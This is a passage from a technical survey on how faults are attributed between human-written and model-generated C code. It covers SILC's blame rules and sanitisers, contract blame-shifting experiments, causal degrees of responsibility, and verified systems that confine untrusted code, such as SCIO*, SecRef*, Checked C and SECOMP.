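puts(s);
free(s);
return 0;                           /* nobody frees u */
```

The caller allocated the record and never freed it. But `copy_name` was the last function to access the record, so under the last-access rule the vendor is responsible for the leak. If the caller had printed `u->name` after the call, the client would have been responsible instead. Le and colleagues' view that a leak is usually the fault of the function that contains it works better here. The last-access rule makes more sense when the final user of a resource was supposed to clean it up, as in Lin and colleagues' own leak example.

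### The vendor exception

Lin and colleagues make an exception to the last-access rule when generated code calls human-written code. Once the vendor is responsible for a resource, it stays responsible even if it passes the resource to a client function. They reason that a developer may not trust generated code, so the vendor should deal with any unsafe behavior that results from its calls to existing functions.

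Suppose a generated function passes a buffer to a human-written logging function, which frees the buffer by mistake. The generated function then reads the buffer, causing a use-after-free. Under the ordinary rule, the client would be responsible because its code freed the buffer, but under the exception, the vendor is responsible. If a contract forbade the logging function to free its argument, the logging function would be responsible.

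This exception is a policy about who should deal with the problem, and it doesn't establish the cause. It may be reasonable for a team adding new code to a system it already trusts. But counts of bugs attributed to the vendor don't measure how often generated code is at fault, because some of those bugs may come from the human-written functions that the generated code calls.

The exception also affects sanitisers. SILC writes a sanitiser only when the side responsible for a resource differs from the side where the error occurs. In the logging example, the error occurs in vendor code and the exception makes the vendor responsible, so SILC's published algorithm would report the bug but not sanitise it, even though the bug arises from an interaction between the two sides.

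### From a bug report to a sanitiser

A project first tells SILC which kinds of bug to look for, how to recognize them and what to do about each. It can use definitions from Pulse, and it has to supply this information only once. SILC then analyzes the generated code and uses the resulting summaries when it analyzes the client. For each function, it does the following:

1. It assigns the function to the vendor if the function has an `@Vendor` annotation, and to the client otherwise.
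2. It adds a `World` fact for each kind of bug to the starting state.
3. It analyzes the function with the rules that track blame.
4. If it finds a manifest error, it compares the side where the error occurs with the side responsible for the resource.
5. If the sides differ, it treats the error as an integration bug, works out the conditions that lead to it and wraps the call to the vendor function.

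The first step depends on accurate labels. If an agent's function has no annotation, SILC treats it as human-written and can't detect a boundary between it and the rest of the client. A function that an agent wrote and a person later edited still counts as either entirely generated or entirely human-written.

The comparison in the fourth step also leaves out bugs that lie wholly within generated code. When `copy_name` fails to check the result of `malloc`, the allocation and the error are both in vendor code. This is an ordinary bug, and the sensible response is to fix or reject the function.

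How SILC finds the conditions for a sanitiser depends on which way the problem resource was moving. If a bad value flows into the vendor function, SILC takes the presumption of the error triple and replaces the function's parameters with the arguments from the call. If a resource escapes from the vendor function, SILC combines the conditions under which the vendor function last handled it with those in the client code. In both cases, it translates the conditions into tests on ordinary C variables. The sanitiser acts before the call for a bad input and after it for a leak.

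The translation loses information because the logic can express that an address is in use, but C has no test for that. SILC approximates it by checking that the pointer isn't null. Lin and colleagues describe this as conservative, meaning that the sanitiser will always block the error. It may also block harmless calls. A use-after-free is the hardest case, since a null check can't distinguish a freed pointer from a usable one. If a call can receive either, a sanitiser built from null checks has to block both or find another condition that separates them.

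### A field that nobody frees

Lin and colleagues' first example comes from OpenNDS, which runs login pages for public Wi-Fi networks. NVD's *CVE-2023-41102 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes several memory leaks in versions before 10.1.3. An attacker could exploit them to use up all available memory and stop the service.

In the example, a generated function frees the record of a connected device but forgets one of its fields, `cpi_query`. In simplified form:

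```c
void free_node(t_client *client) {      /* vendor */
    free(client->token);
    free(client);                       /* cpi_query is still allocated */
}
```

The program does not crash when the function returns to its human-written caller, but it no longer has any pointer to the memory that held `cpi_query`. SILC finds the leak in the client's world, but the vendor is responsible because the generated function was the last to handle the resource. This is an integration bug because the side where the leak is found differs from the side responsible for it.

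The leak happens only if `cpi_query` points to something, so the sanitiser has to check for that. It also has to save the pointer before the call, because the record won't exist afterward. A suitable wrapper would look roughly like this:

```c
void sanitised_free_node(t_client *client) {
    char *query = client->cpi_query;
    free_node(client);
    if (query != NULL) free(query);
}
```

Here the last-access rule points to the function that most programmers would want to fix, because a function meant to free a record should normally free everything that belongs to the record.

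The wrapper could cause a worse bug later, although Lin and colleagues don't test for this. If a developer asks a newer model to regenerate `free_node` and the new version correctly frees `cpi_query`, the wrapper will free it a second time. The original leak only wasted memory, but a double free can corrupt memory, and attackers can sometimes exploit it to take control of a program.

Such a change is quite plausible. OSV's *CVE-2023-41102*, an entry in an open-source vulnerability database, lists OpenNDS's own record-freeing function, `_client_list_free_node`, among the functions the maintainers changed to fix the leaks. A project that had wrapped the old function would need to remove the wrapper when it adopted the corrected one.

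An OpenSSL maintainer raised a similar concern about a leak fix that Le and colleagues proposed. A web server function added an object to a list and relied on the list to free it later. If the list was null, the addition silently failed and the object leaked. Their fix freed the object separately, and the maintainer warned that this might free it twice. The maintainer's alternative did not stop the leak. The proposed fix was safe in this case because the library counts the remaining references to each object. Ordinary C memory has no such count, so a project that uses SILC should rerun it whenever a wrapped function changes and treat each wrapper as temporary.

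### A null pointer on the second pass

The second example comes from GPAC, a multimedia toolkit. Human-written code reads an animation file one piece at a time in a loop. On some passes, it calls a generated function, `swf_svg_add_iso_sample`, which copies data into a new packet. The generated function checks that it has received memory for the packet but doesn't check that the `data` pointer is valid. In simplified form, with some names changed:

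```c
char *packet = new_packet(length);
if (packet == NULL) return GF_OUT_OF_MEM;
memcpy(packet, data, length);         /* fails if data is NULL */
```

On its own, the generated function has only a latent bug, so a tool that reports only manifest bugs would let it through. The bug becomes manifest because of what the client does between calls:

| Event | Code running | Side responsible for the pointer afterward |
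|---|---|---|
| The program prepares some data | Client | Client |
| The generated function copies the data | Vendor | Vendor |
| The program sets the pointer to null | Client | Client |
| On the next pass, the generated function tries to copy from the null pointer | Vendor | Client, because the operation failed |

The error occurs on the vendor's side, inside `memcpy`, but SILC blames the client because it was the last side to use the pointer successfully. A crash report would show the generated function at the top, with little indication that the null value came from an earlier pass through the loop.

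The bad value flows into the vendor function, so the sanitiser checks it before the call. The body of the wrapper amounts to this:

```c
GF_Err status = GF_BAD_PARAM;           /* the answer for a null pointer */
if (data != NULL)
    status = swf_svg_add_iso_sample(user, data, ...);
return status;
```

This prevents the null dereference but may change what the program does. The loop continues only while it gets the status `GF_OK`. If `GF_BAD_PARAM` reaches the loop, the program will stop reading the file and the rest of the animation will be missing. If the second call had nothing to copy, returning `GF_OK` and continuing would have been better. The analysis has no specification of the function's purpose, so it can't determine which response is right.

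As with `read_u32`, blame also depends on the precondition, so the client is at fault only if `data` was never allowed to be null. SILC infers what the code needs to run safely, but a human author may have intended the function to accept more inputs than that. When generated code replaces a function that existing callers have used without trouble, a developer should check how the old version treated the same input before changing those callers.

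### What the experiments measured

Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o rewrite 102 functions from 19 open-source projects, producing 1,020 versions. They then ran SILC on the projects with the new functions in place. For functions with no known issues, 34% to 40% of the generated versions that compiled had a bug.

That percentage excludes versions that didn't compile. Of all the versions the models wrote for these functions, 28% to 32% were buggy, which implies that roughly a fifth failed to compile. The higher figure is more useful to a project deciding whether to merge code, since it can't merge a function that doesn't compile. The lower figure better describes how often a request produced code that compiled but had a memory bug. Neither gives the share of requests that produced good code, because some of the remaining versions may have returned wrong results.

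Both models are now old, so the rates only show what programmers could expect in 2024. They are also hard to compare with the rates for human code. Lin and colleagues based their claim that generated code was safer than the developers' code on functions they had chosen because the human versions were faulty. The human failure rate for those functions was 100% by design, so a model could beat it by getting a single version right. The functions with no known issues have the opposite problem, since their human versions had already passed as clean. A fair comparison would choose functions regardless of whether the original had a bug.

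The reported 100% success rate for sanitising covers only the bugs that Pulse proved. Pulse examines a limited number of paths through loops, and SILC handles only three kinds of error. SILC doesn't look for classic buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), these overflows accounted for 50.2% of the 58,061 warnings that static analyzers produced about human-written C. A project that sanitised every bug SILC found could still have many other memory errors.

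A sanitising rate doesn't show whether the program still works. A wrapper that returned an error for every input would prevent every null dereference inside the function. To judge whether sanitisers are useful, a project would need to run its tests with the wrappers in place and count how many valid calls they blocked.

The experiments do provide good evidence for the narrower claim that generated functions can look reasonable, compile and still cause memory errors in the surrounding program, and that a tool can find some of these errors automatically in real projects. The OpenNDS and GPAC cases are convincing whichever model wrote the code, because a reader can follow each one from the generated line to the failure.

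### Newer evidence about generated C

Later comparisons don't support a simple ranking of human and generated C. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, the analyzers flagged 8.9% of the human-written C samples. The flagged human functions had an average of 2.32 issues each, more than those of any model. The models' code had fewer of the most serious memory-safety warnings but more warnings about a kind of race condition in which something a program has checked may change before the program uses it. The analyzers gave 3,089 of these race condition warnings for the human code and between 3,739 and 6,593 for each model's code. These figures are based on analyzer warnings rather than proven bugs, so they measure something different from SILC's results.

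*Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) gives an example of the mistakes GPT-4o made when it had to reason about memory. In jansson, a C library for JSON data, one code path freed the variable `key` and then used it in an error message. The human fix produced the message before freeing `key`. When asked to fix the use-after-free, GPT-4o left the faulty use in place and added a call to reduce the reference count of a different object, which had no reference count at that point.

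If generated code contained that jansson bug, SILC would help little in assigning blame, since the same function frees the memory and then uses it. SILC is more useful for code like the GPAC function, where each part might pass a review on its own. None of the newer comparisons measures how often current models make that kind of integration mistake.

### Where the method has gone since

Lin and colleagues appear not to have revised their paper since posting it on 24 October 2024, and nobody seems to have published a successor to SILC or an independent test of it. The practical value of its blame rules is therefore uncertain. For example, nobody has shown that developers fix bugs faster with SILC's verdicts than with Pulse's ordinary reports.

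Infer, the analyzer underneath SILC, is still maintained. It is Meta's open-source collection of program analyses, and it has replaced its older biabduction engine with Pulse. The documentation page Infer's *Pulse* lists support for C, C++, Objective-C, Java and Hack, but not Python. A team that wanted to rebuild SILC could therefore start from Infer, though it would have to add the blame rules and sanitisers itself.

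*Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) presents a logic that might produce more precise sanitisers by reasoning backward from an error to its causes. Its triples guarantee that every state in the presumption can lead to the error, whereas an ordinary incorrectness triple guarantees only that some state does. For the function that crashes when `n` is 7, the backward logic would reject a presumption that allowed any `n`. A sanitiser based on that presumption would stop every call, while one based on `n = 7` would stop only the bad call. SILC's conditions may often be precise enough already. The backward logic would formally guarantee that precision, but it still wouldn't show which side should make the change.

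Researchers have also begun to use incorrectness logic to check bug reports that models write. *Mizzle* (Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti, 2026) requires a model to prove that each bug it reports can happen. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal argument, then accepts or rejects the proof. In one example, two threads add items to a shared list at the same time and one item disappears. Triggering this failure often takes more than a thousand runs of the program, but a proof only has to describe one sequence of steps that leads to it.

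Mizzle works on programs in a subset of OCaml, not C. A model using it certified deliberately planted bugs for less than a dollar each on average, and found and certified two previously unknown bugs in a library of concurrent data structures. The proofs establish that a reported bug is real, but not whether the human-written or the generated code is to blame. To assign blame, someone would still have to choose a rule for who is responsible, as Lin and colleagues did.

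## Does blame point to the code that contains the bug?

Blame often points first to code that has no mistake. A contract system reports which component broke a stated obligation, but the mistake may be in another component that has no contract and so no stated obligation to break. Even the theory of correct blame guarantees only that the blamed component controlled the bad value at some point.

Papers on contracts have long claimed, based mostly on anecdotes, that blame helps programmers find bugs. *Does Blame Shifting Work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) reports the first rigorous test of that claim.

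### From primes to sift

Their example is a program that lists the prime numbers by repeatedly removing multiples. Rewritten in Python, it looks like this:

```python
def sift(n, numbers):              # remove the multiples of n
    return (k for k in numbers if k % n != 1)   # bug: should be != 0

def sieve(numbers):
    first = next(numbers)
    yield first
    yield from sieve(sift(first, numbers))

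primes = sieve(count(2))           # start from 2, 3, 4, ...
```

Because of the bug, `sift` removes numbers that leave a remainder of 1, so the list begins 2, 4 instead of 2, 3. A contract on `primes` requires every element to be prime. When the program reaches 4, the system blames `primes`, although that line is correct and only passes on what `sieve` returned.

A programmer who finds nothing wrong with `primes` can add contracts to the functions that supply it:

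| Most precise contract added so far | Component the system blames |
|---|---|
| `primes` contains only prime numbers | `primes` |
| `sieve` returns a stream of integers | `primes` |
| `sieve` returns no number divisible by an earlier one | `sieve` |
| `sift` returns no number divisible by `n` | `sift` |

Programmers call this blame shifting. The vague contract on `sieve` doesn't catch the error because it only requires an integer, and 4 is an integer. The faulty function is blamed only if someone has specified what it should do.

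### Testing blame shifting on planted bugs

To test this process on larger programs, Lazarek and colleagues wrote contracts for every component at three levels: no requirement, a type-like requirement, and the most precise description of the component's behavior they could express. A configuration assigns one level to each component, so a program with three components has 27 configurations. The configurations form a lattice ordered by precision, with no requirements at the bottom and the most precise contracts at the top.

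A blame trail starts at any configuration in which the system blames a component. The experiment makes the contracts around that component one level more precise, runs the program again, and repeats this until it can go no further. Lazarek and colleagues tested two hypotheses:

- **Blame Trail:** every trail ends with blame on the component that contains the bug.
- **Search Progress:** no step along a trail moves blame further from the bug. The distance is the number of moves between components on the path from the bug to the component that the system blames.

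They used seven Racket programs with 35 to 541 lines and 10 to 59 components, including a game-map generator and an interpreter for the language Forth. They planted each bug with one small edit, such as replacing a plus with a minus, reversing a condition or deleting a statement. The largest program had about 10²⁸ configurations, so they sampled trails at random.

Both hypotheses held for 43,466 of the 43,745 trails, or 99.4%. Blame settled on the wrong component in 276 of the other trails and moved away from the bug at some point in the remaining three.

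This is good evidence that blame shifting can work, but the conditions were favorable. Trails began only where a contract had already failed. The experiment used 228 of the 1,411 altered programs that the edits produced, leaving out those in which even the most precise contracts detected nothing and some that needed too much time or memory. Each program had a single bug in a single place. Experts had also written precise contracts for all of its components, and few real projects have anything comparable.

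### Where blame shifting fails

All 276 trails that ended in the wrong place came from the map generator, where they made up about 7% of the trails. The bugs changed how often one component took numbers from a sequence that several components shared. A simplified version looks like this:

```python
numbers = [1, 2, 3, 30]

def use_small(n): ...              # contract: n is at most 10

def ask_for_two():
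    for i in range(3):             # bug: should be range(2)
        use_small(numbers.pop(0))

def ask_for_one():
    use_small(numbers.pop(0))      # receives 30

ask_for_two()
ask_for_one()
```

The faulty function, `ask_for_two`, takes three small numbers instead of two and finishes without an error. The next function then receives 30 and gets the blame. No contract on the individual values can shift the blame back to `ask_for_two`, because every value it handled was acceptable. The program depends on a rule about how many numbers each function may take, and Racket's standard contracts had no direct way to express that rule. Moy and Felleisen's later trace contracts might be able to express it.

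The three exceptions to Search Progress came from KCFA, a program that analyzes other programs. In a simplified version, a container should hold a number but holds a true-or-false value. A more precise contract moves the blame from a function without the bug to the faulty container, but the distance measure counts this as a step away from the bug because it leaves out steps that the program takes while checking contracts. Here, a contract check had opened the container. All three trails still ended at the bug, so the exceptions mostly result from how distance is measured.

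Contracts can also change the behavior of the program they check. In KCFA, one contract tested whether a value belonged to a set. In Racket, such a test can give the value a new identification number, and these numbers affect the order in which a program goes through a set. Lazarek and colleagues had to substitute data structures with a fixed order before they could compare runs.

### Why generated code needs contracts too

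If a person wrote `primes` with its precise contract and a model wrote `sieve` and `sift` with no contracts, the contract system would blame the person's code for the model's mistake. This is because only the person's contract is precise enough to detect the mistake. Lazarek and colleagues did not study generated code, but their example implies that this can happen in any project where people specify their own modules carefully and merge generated ones without specifications.

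Generated code therefore needs contracts too, and type-like ones often won't be enough. A project could add precise contracts gradually, starting where values pass from generated code into human-written code and moving further inside when blame lands on the generated side. Until both sides have comparable contracts, a count of blame verdicts would be a poor measure of which side makes more mistakes.

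### Does the blame itself help?

A failed contract also produces a stack trace, the list of function calls in progress when the program stopped. The trace alone might lead a programmer to the bug. Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types* that the earlier experiment could not separate the effect of blame from that of the stack trace, and designed a new one that could.

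Each test program mixes typed and untyped modules and has a mistake planted in an untyped module. A simulated "rational programmer" reads the error, adds types to one module that the error points to, and runs the program again. The search succeeds when the type checker rejects the module with the mistake. One version follows the blame, or the stack trace if there is no blame. Another always picks the first untyped module in the stack trace.

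Lazarek and colleagues ran these searches on 72,192 debugging scenarios drawn from ten programs. They compared three ways of enforcing types. Full checks cover everything that crosses between typed and untyped code. Shallow checks test only a value's outer shape, such as whether it is a list, and not its contents. The third method, used by TypeScript, has no run-time type checks and leaves only the language's ordinary errors.

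In a second experiment, described in *How to Evaluate Blame for Gradual Types, Part 2*, Lazarek, Greenman and colleagues (2023) planted errors in the description of an untyped library's types and left the library's code unchanged. The agent in the earlier example made this kind of mistake when it wrongly annotated a discount. The experiment had 29,400 scenarios.

| Information the simulated programmer used | Success when the code was wrong (2021) | Success when the type description was wrong (2023) |
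|---|---|---|
| Full checks, with blame | 85% to 90% | Nearly 90% |
| Shallow checks, with blame | 85% to 90% | Nearly 70% |
| Full checks, stack trace only | Under 80% | About 45% |
| Shallow checks, stack trace only | Under 80% | Slightly lower than with no checks |
| No type checks, stack trace only | Under 80% | Just under 65% |

When the code was wrong, blame made a modest difference. In about 11% of scenarios, blame with full checks succeeded where the stack trace failed, and the reverse never happened. But in most scenarios the stack trace was enough, and blame didn't shorten the search. The 2021 experiment included only mistakes that would eventually cause an error even without type checks, which favored the stack trace. A smaller trial on three of the programs suggested that blame with full checks might help much more without that restriction.

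Blame mattered far more when the type description was wrong. Full checks stop the program as soon as a bad value crosses the boundary, when the stack trace usually lists only the code that uses the library. A programmer who ignored the blame would search the wrong modules, so full checks without blame did worse than no checks. The 2023 scenarios somewhat favored full checks because Lazarek and colleagues kept only mistakes that those checks could detect.

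In the 2023 experiment, a search succeeded when it exposed a conflict between the library and its type description. The error message blamed the library on the assumption that the description was correct, so a person would still have to decide which one to change.

### What real developers did

The rational programmer is a simulation that always follows its procedure. Lazarek and colleagues acknowledge that real developers often don't and would have to work out the missing types themselves. Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and colleagues (2025) write that the model still needs to be validated in practice. They observed real developers but tested a different aid, the program slice, which hides the parts of a program that cannot have contributed to an error. Unlike blame, a slice doesn't single out one component.

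Thirty developers each worked on six short TypeScript programs and had slices for three of them. The slices were prepared in advance and shown in a mock-up tool. The developers could not edit the code, but they marked what they would change and explained why.

One program was a version of the shared-sequence example above, with a list of strings that also contained one number. A loop took three strings instead of two, so the next function received the number and the program failed. The researchers regard the loop as the mistake. Without a slice, 36% of the developers marked the line where the failure occurred. With a slice, 6% did, but 78% wanted to change the contents of the list.

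Those developers were not clearly wrong, because replacing the number with a string would also stop the failure, and nothing in the program specified that the number belonged there. The study suggests that slices change where developers look, but it was small and did not compare slices with blame. Nobody seems to have shown that real developers fix bugs faster when they follow blame.

### Fault as what would have prevented the failure

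Another way to define fault is the but-for test from law, under which a piece of code caused a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. This test doesn't require a contract on each component, so it might seem to avoid the problem of `primes` taking the blame for `sift`.

The but-for test gives a strange answer when there are two sufficient causes. Suppose a program stops if either of two functions returns an invalid value, and both do. Correcting only one function would not keep the program running, so neither counts as a cause under the test. Theories of actual causality, developed by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, handle this by also considering what would have happened if something else had been different. If one function had worked, correcting the other would have kept the program running, so both count as causes.

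Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and blame*, turn this idea into a number:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the cause in question. For each of the two functions, k is 1, so each has a degree of 1/2. A function that could have prevented the failure on its own has a degree of 1. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

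Their "degree of blame" is the degree of responsibility that an agent should have expected, given what the agent knew. This differs from the verdict of a contract system. In one example, a child is responsible for his father's death but may have a degree of blame of 0, because of what the child could reasonably have known. In another, Joe's degree of blame for Glenn's cold is 1/3. It rises if we judge him after Glenn has fallen ill, since we then know that Glenn was not immune. Generated code raises a similar hindsight problem. After a crash, a missing check looks obvious, even if nothing in the prompt or the surrounding code suggested that the function would need it.

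Other researchers have applied counterfactual reasoning directly to software. *Program Actions as Actual Causes* (2015) treats program actions as possible causes, with the goal of accountability. Gregor Gössler and Daniel Le Métayer developed a method for systems built from components. It uses a record of one run that violated a safety property to analyze what would have happened if a particular component had behaved correctly. This can distinguish a component whose error contributed to the violation from one whose error made no difference. However, the method requires a specification of correct behavior for each component.

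### When either side could have prevented it

The null-pointer example from Lin and colleagues shows why the specification is hard to avoid. Human-written code passes a null pointer to a generated function, which tries to copy data from it without checking. Consider two possible changes:

| Change | Does the program still try to copy from a null pointer? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| The human-written code skips the call when there is no data | No |
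| The generated function returns early when the pointer is null | No |

Either change alone would have prevented the failure, so both sides pass the but-for test. Both also have a degree of responsibility of 1, because neither needs another change first to make a difference. The formula can divide responsibility among causes that were each sufficient for the failure, but this failure needed both sides, so they tie.

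The answer also depends on which alternative we compare the code with. The human-written code frees the old data and then sets the pointer to null. If we removed only the second step, the pointer would still hold the address of freed memory, and the next call would cause a use-after-free. A fair test needs a correct alternative, so someone again has to decide what is correct.

Blame depends on a precondition, because the human-written code is at fault only if callers must never pass a null pointer. That code contains some evidence that they may. When it clears the pointer, it also sets the recorded size of the data to 0, so its author may have meant the pair to signal that there was nothing to add. The person who writes the prompt could state in advance whether the data may be null, and a contract could then enforce that rule.

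The prime-number program has a similar tie if we ask only what would stop the contract from failing. `primes` could filter out every number that isn't prime, and its contract would then hold despite the bug in `sift`, but the output would still be missing 3 and every other odd prime, which `sift` has already removed. We call `sift` the faulty function because, according to the comment above it, it should remove multiples of `n`. Lazarek and colleagues could measure whether blame reached the bug because they had started from working programs and knew what they had changed. A project that merges a newly generated function has no such reference for correct behavior unless someone writes down what the function should do.

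## Can trusted code be protected from generated code that nobody has verified?

A project can protect its trusted code from a generated function by setting rules for what the function must never do and enforcing them whatever code the model wrote. It doesn't have to describe everything the function should do. Researchers have built several such systems and proved theorems about most of them. Their papers are mostly about unverified code in general, such as third-party libraries, but the theorems also cover generated code because they hold for any code on the untrusted side.

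Suppose people have written and verified a web server that calls a generated request handler. The handler may write only to the connection of the client it is serving, because a write to another connection could send one customer's data to someone else. In Python, the arrangement would look roughly like this:

```python
def serve(client, handler):              # human-written and verified
    request = read_request(client)
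    def send(response):
        return write(client, response)   # always the current client
    if handler(client, request, send) is ERROR:
        write(client, "400 Bad Request")

def handler(client, request, send):      # generated and unverified
    return send(make_page(request))
```

This handler obeys the rule because it writes only through `send`. The server also has to be safe from handlers that don't.

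### Proving the server and checking the handler

The example comes from *Securing Verified IO Programs Against Unverified Code in F\** (Andrici, Ciobâcă and colleagues, 2023). F\* is a language in which programmers can prove facts about their code. The verified server is proven to respond to every request, but the proof assumes certain things about the handler, including that it has actually replied whenever it reports success. Ordinary compilers for such languages discard these assumptions, so the proof no longer guarantees a response if a handler reports success without replying.

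The researchers' system, SCIO\*, turns the assumptions into two kinds of run-time checks. Contracts check what passes between the server and the handler, and a monitor checks each of the handler's input and output operations before it happens. Both are necessary. A contract that runs when the handler returns could detect that the handler had read a password file, but by then it might have sent the passwords elsewhere. The monitor can't catch a handler that reports success without replying, because there is no operation to block.

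| Rule | How SCIO\* establishes it | What happens if the handler breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Every request gets a response | Proof before running | The handler can't break it |
| `send` writes only to the current client | Proof before running | The handler can't break it |
| The handler sends a valid response, and only once | Contract, at each call to `send` | `send` returns an error and writes nothing |
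| A handler that reports success has replied | Contract, when the handler returns | The server sends a 400 error |
| The handler never writes to a connection directly | Monitor, before each operation | The write doesn't happen |
| The handler opens files only in one folder | Monitor, before each operation | The file stays closed |

A proof therefore shows that writes through `send` follow the rule about the client's connection, and the monitor blocks all other writes. It even blocks a direct write to the right client, which would bypass the check that the response is valid. The handler can't avoid the monitor because its type gives it access to input and output only through functions it receives as an argument, which are already wrapped in checks.

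Andrici and colleagues proved that the server answers every request whatever handler it is linked with. They also proved a stronger security theorem, that an unverified handler can do no more harm to the compiled server than a source-language handler could do to the original one, given the same checks. F\* checked both proofs. The researchers then ran the server with five hostile handlers. Two either reported success without replying or sent an invalid response, and the others tried to open the password file, write directly to the client or open a new socket. The checks stopped all five. The server also worked with a harmless handler and a real browser.

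When a check fails, SCIO\* returns an error so that one bad handler can't crash the server. It doesn't assign blame as Racket's contracts do, but it is easy to tell which side was at fault, because the server's obligations have been proved and the run-time checks apply only to the handler. As in Wadler and Findler's theorem about typed code, a guarantee on one side leaves only the other side to blame. The rule being checked could still be wrong. For example, a handler that needs a page template from another folder would fail the check without having a bug.

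The guarantee covers only handlers that are written in a subset of F\* and that F\* can prove will finish. To run the server and handlers, the researchers translated them into OCaml, a step nobody has verified. They give no timings, though they did limit the monitor's work. It keeps two short lists and a flag that shows whether the current request has a response, rather than storing every past event.

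### When the two sides share memory

So far the server has given the handler only values and a function. If it also gives the handler a list of response headers to fill in, the two sides share memory. The handler can keep a reference to the list and change it during a later call. If the server afterward adds one of its own session records to the list, the handler can change that record too, although the server never passed it directly. A verifier that can't determine what the two sides share has to assume that each call to the handler may have changed everything.

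*SecRef* (Andrici, Ahman and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to protect a verified program's private memory from unverified code. New memory starts as private, and the programmer can permanently label it shareable. Before the program runs, F\* proves that only shareable memory reaches the unverified code and that shareable memory never points to private memory. The unverified code can then change only shareable memory, so everything proved about private memory still holds after the call. The labels exist only in the proof and add no run-time overhead.

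The contents of shared memory still need run-time checks. In the researchers' example, an automatic grader runs a student's unverified function, which should sort a list. The grade is private, so a proof guarantees that the student's code can't change it. The list is shareable, so a contract checks afterward that it is sorted, contains the same values as before and doesn't loop back on itself. A third label covers private memory that the trusted side's functions may update when unverified code calls them. The server could use it for a counter of calls to `send`.

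This guarantee holds only if the unverified code can't invent references, which is true in F\* but not in C, where a program can treat any number as an address. SecRef\* doesn't model input and output, and SCIO\* doesn't model mutable memory. A real handler would usually use both, so it could save the `send` function for one client and call it while serving another, writing the second client's data to the first client's connection. Neither system has to consider this attack, but a combined system would have to prevent it by making each `send` expire with its request.

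### Checked C

A handler written in C can break the rule without writing to any connection. If it writes past the end of a buffer, it may overwrite the variable where the server stores the current client's connection number. The server's own correct code will then send the next response to the wrong client.

Checked C, an extension of C from Microsoft Research, guards against errors of this kind. Programmers give pointers more precise types and mark stretches of code as checked:

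```c
void fill(_Array_ptr<char> page : count(n), int n) _Checked {
    page[n] = 'x';      /* one past the end, so the program stops */
}
```

The compiler rejects ordinary C pointers inside checked regions. *Fat Pointers for Temporal Memory Safety of C* (2022) explains that it also rejects conversions from ordinary pointers to checked ones. Some checks must happen while the program runs, and any attempt to use a null pointer or go outside an array stops the program.

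*A Formal Model of Checked C* (2022) summarizes a theorem that Ruef and colleagues proved in *Achieving Safety Incrementally with Checked C* (2019): if a well-typed program commits a spatial memory violation, such as using an address outside an array, the execution of code outside the checked regions is to blame.

Under the theorem, a checked server is not at fault for a spatial violation, but it is not necessarily protected from one. If the generated handler is unchecked, it can still overwrite the server's memory, and the program may crash later in the server's code. A developer would know to look for the cause in unchecked code, but the memory would already have been overwritten. It is safer to require the generated handler to be checked, so that its own overflow stops the program before it changes anything. If the server then contains the only unchecked code, the theorem implies that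 any remaining spatial violation is the fault of the human-written code.

Stopping the program also disconnects every other client, so an attacker who finds the overflow can still shut the server down. *Beyond Single-Vulnerability Evaluation* (2026) notes that Checked C doesn't cover use-after-free errors.

According to *Enabling Memory Safety of C Programs using LLMs* (2024), developers who moved parts of the FreeBSD kernel to Checked C reported essentially no slowdown. The main burden is rewriting the code, which the paper's method is meant to reduce by using language models. The compiler can't use every fact a programmer knows, so if an array's length follows from a custom rule in the program, the programmer may have to add the length as an argument and change every caller to supply it.

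### Confining the damage to one compartment

Compartments limit the damage from a memory error but do not prevent it. The programmer divides a C program into parts with separate memory, and each part can call only the functions listed in its interface. However, C leaves the effects of a memory error undefined, so after an out-of-bounds write, the language standard guarantees nothing about the rest of the program, including parts that had no errors.

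*When Good Components Go Bad* (Abate, Azevedo de Amorim et al., 2018) defines what a compiler must do to protect the rest of a program when one compartment is compromised. Each compartment keeps its guarantees until it triggers undefined behavior itself, after which the definition assumes that an attacker controls it. The attacker can still make the compartment's permitted calls, but can do only what ordinary code with the same interface could have done.

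A programmer can therefore check the server's source code against the worst possible handler with that interface, without thinking about machine code. The result depends heavily on the interface. In an example from Abate and colleagues, a program reads a request, parses it, processes it and writes a result. There are two goals:

- The program should respond only to requests that it has received.
- It should write only valid data.

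In the original version, the parsing compartment reads the requests and the processing compartment writes the results. An attacker who takes over the parser can make the program respond to a request that nobody sent, and one who takes over the processor can defeat both goals. In the improved version, a small third compartment does all the reading, validating and writing. Both goals then hold even if an attacker controls the other two compartments.

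The web server could follow the same design. The handler would have no `send` function and no permission to write. It would return its response to the server, which would write it to the current client. An overflow inside the handler could then produce a bad response but couldn't send it over a different connection.

The proof works by finding an innocent explanation for each attack. Suppose the handler suffers an overflow and the compiled program then makes some harmful sequence of calls. The proof replaces the handler with C code that has no undefined behavior and makes the same calls in the same order. It does this with a counter that selects the next call. The proof then considers the original server running with this replacement, which can end in two ways:

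1. The whole harmful sequence occurs. The server's source code already allowed it, so the compiler added no new danger.
2. The server triggers undefined behavior first. A step called "blame" shows that the server caused it, because the replacement has none. The server then counts as compromised too, and the argument starts again with both sides replaced.

Blame here is a step in a mathematical argument, and a developer never sees it as an error message.

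The 2018 proof covered a small language built for the purpose and assumed that the compiler translated correct programs correctly. *SECOMP* (Thibault, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to C, starting from CompCert, a C compiler that already had a machine-checked proof of correctness. The SECOMP compiler assigns every function and global variable to a compartment. In the assembly language it produces, each memory access must stay within its compartment, and each call or return between compartments must match the interfaces.

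Thibault and colleagues found a flaw in the design when they could not complete two parts of the proof. A compartment could pass arguments to another, regain control through a callback, and then change the arguments it had already passed. They fixed this by making old arguments read-only.

The guarantee was still incomplete in 2024. The researchers had machine-checked the main steps but had not joined them into one proof. They tested one remaining assumption on more than 100,000 random cases instead of proving it. The proofs also extend only to an idealized assembly language in which compartments are isolated by definition. Real hardware has to provide that isolation, and the researchers' prototype for CHERI, a processor design with protected pointers, was unverified.

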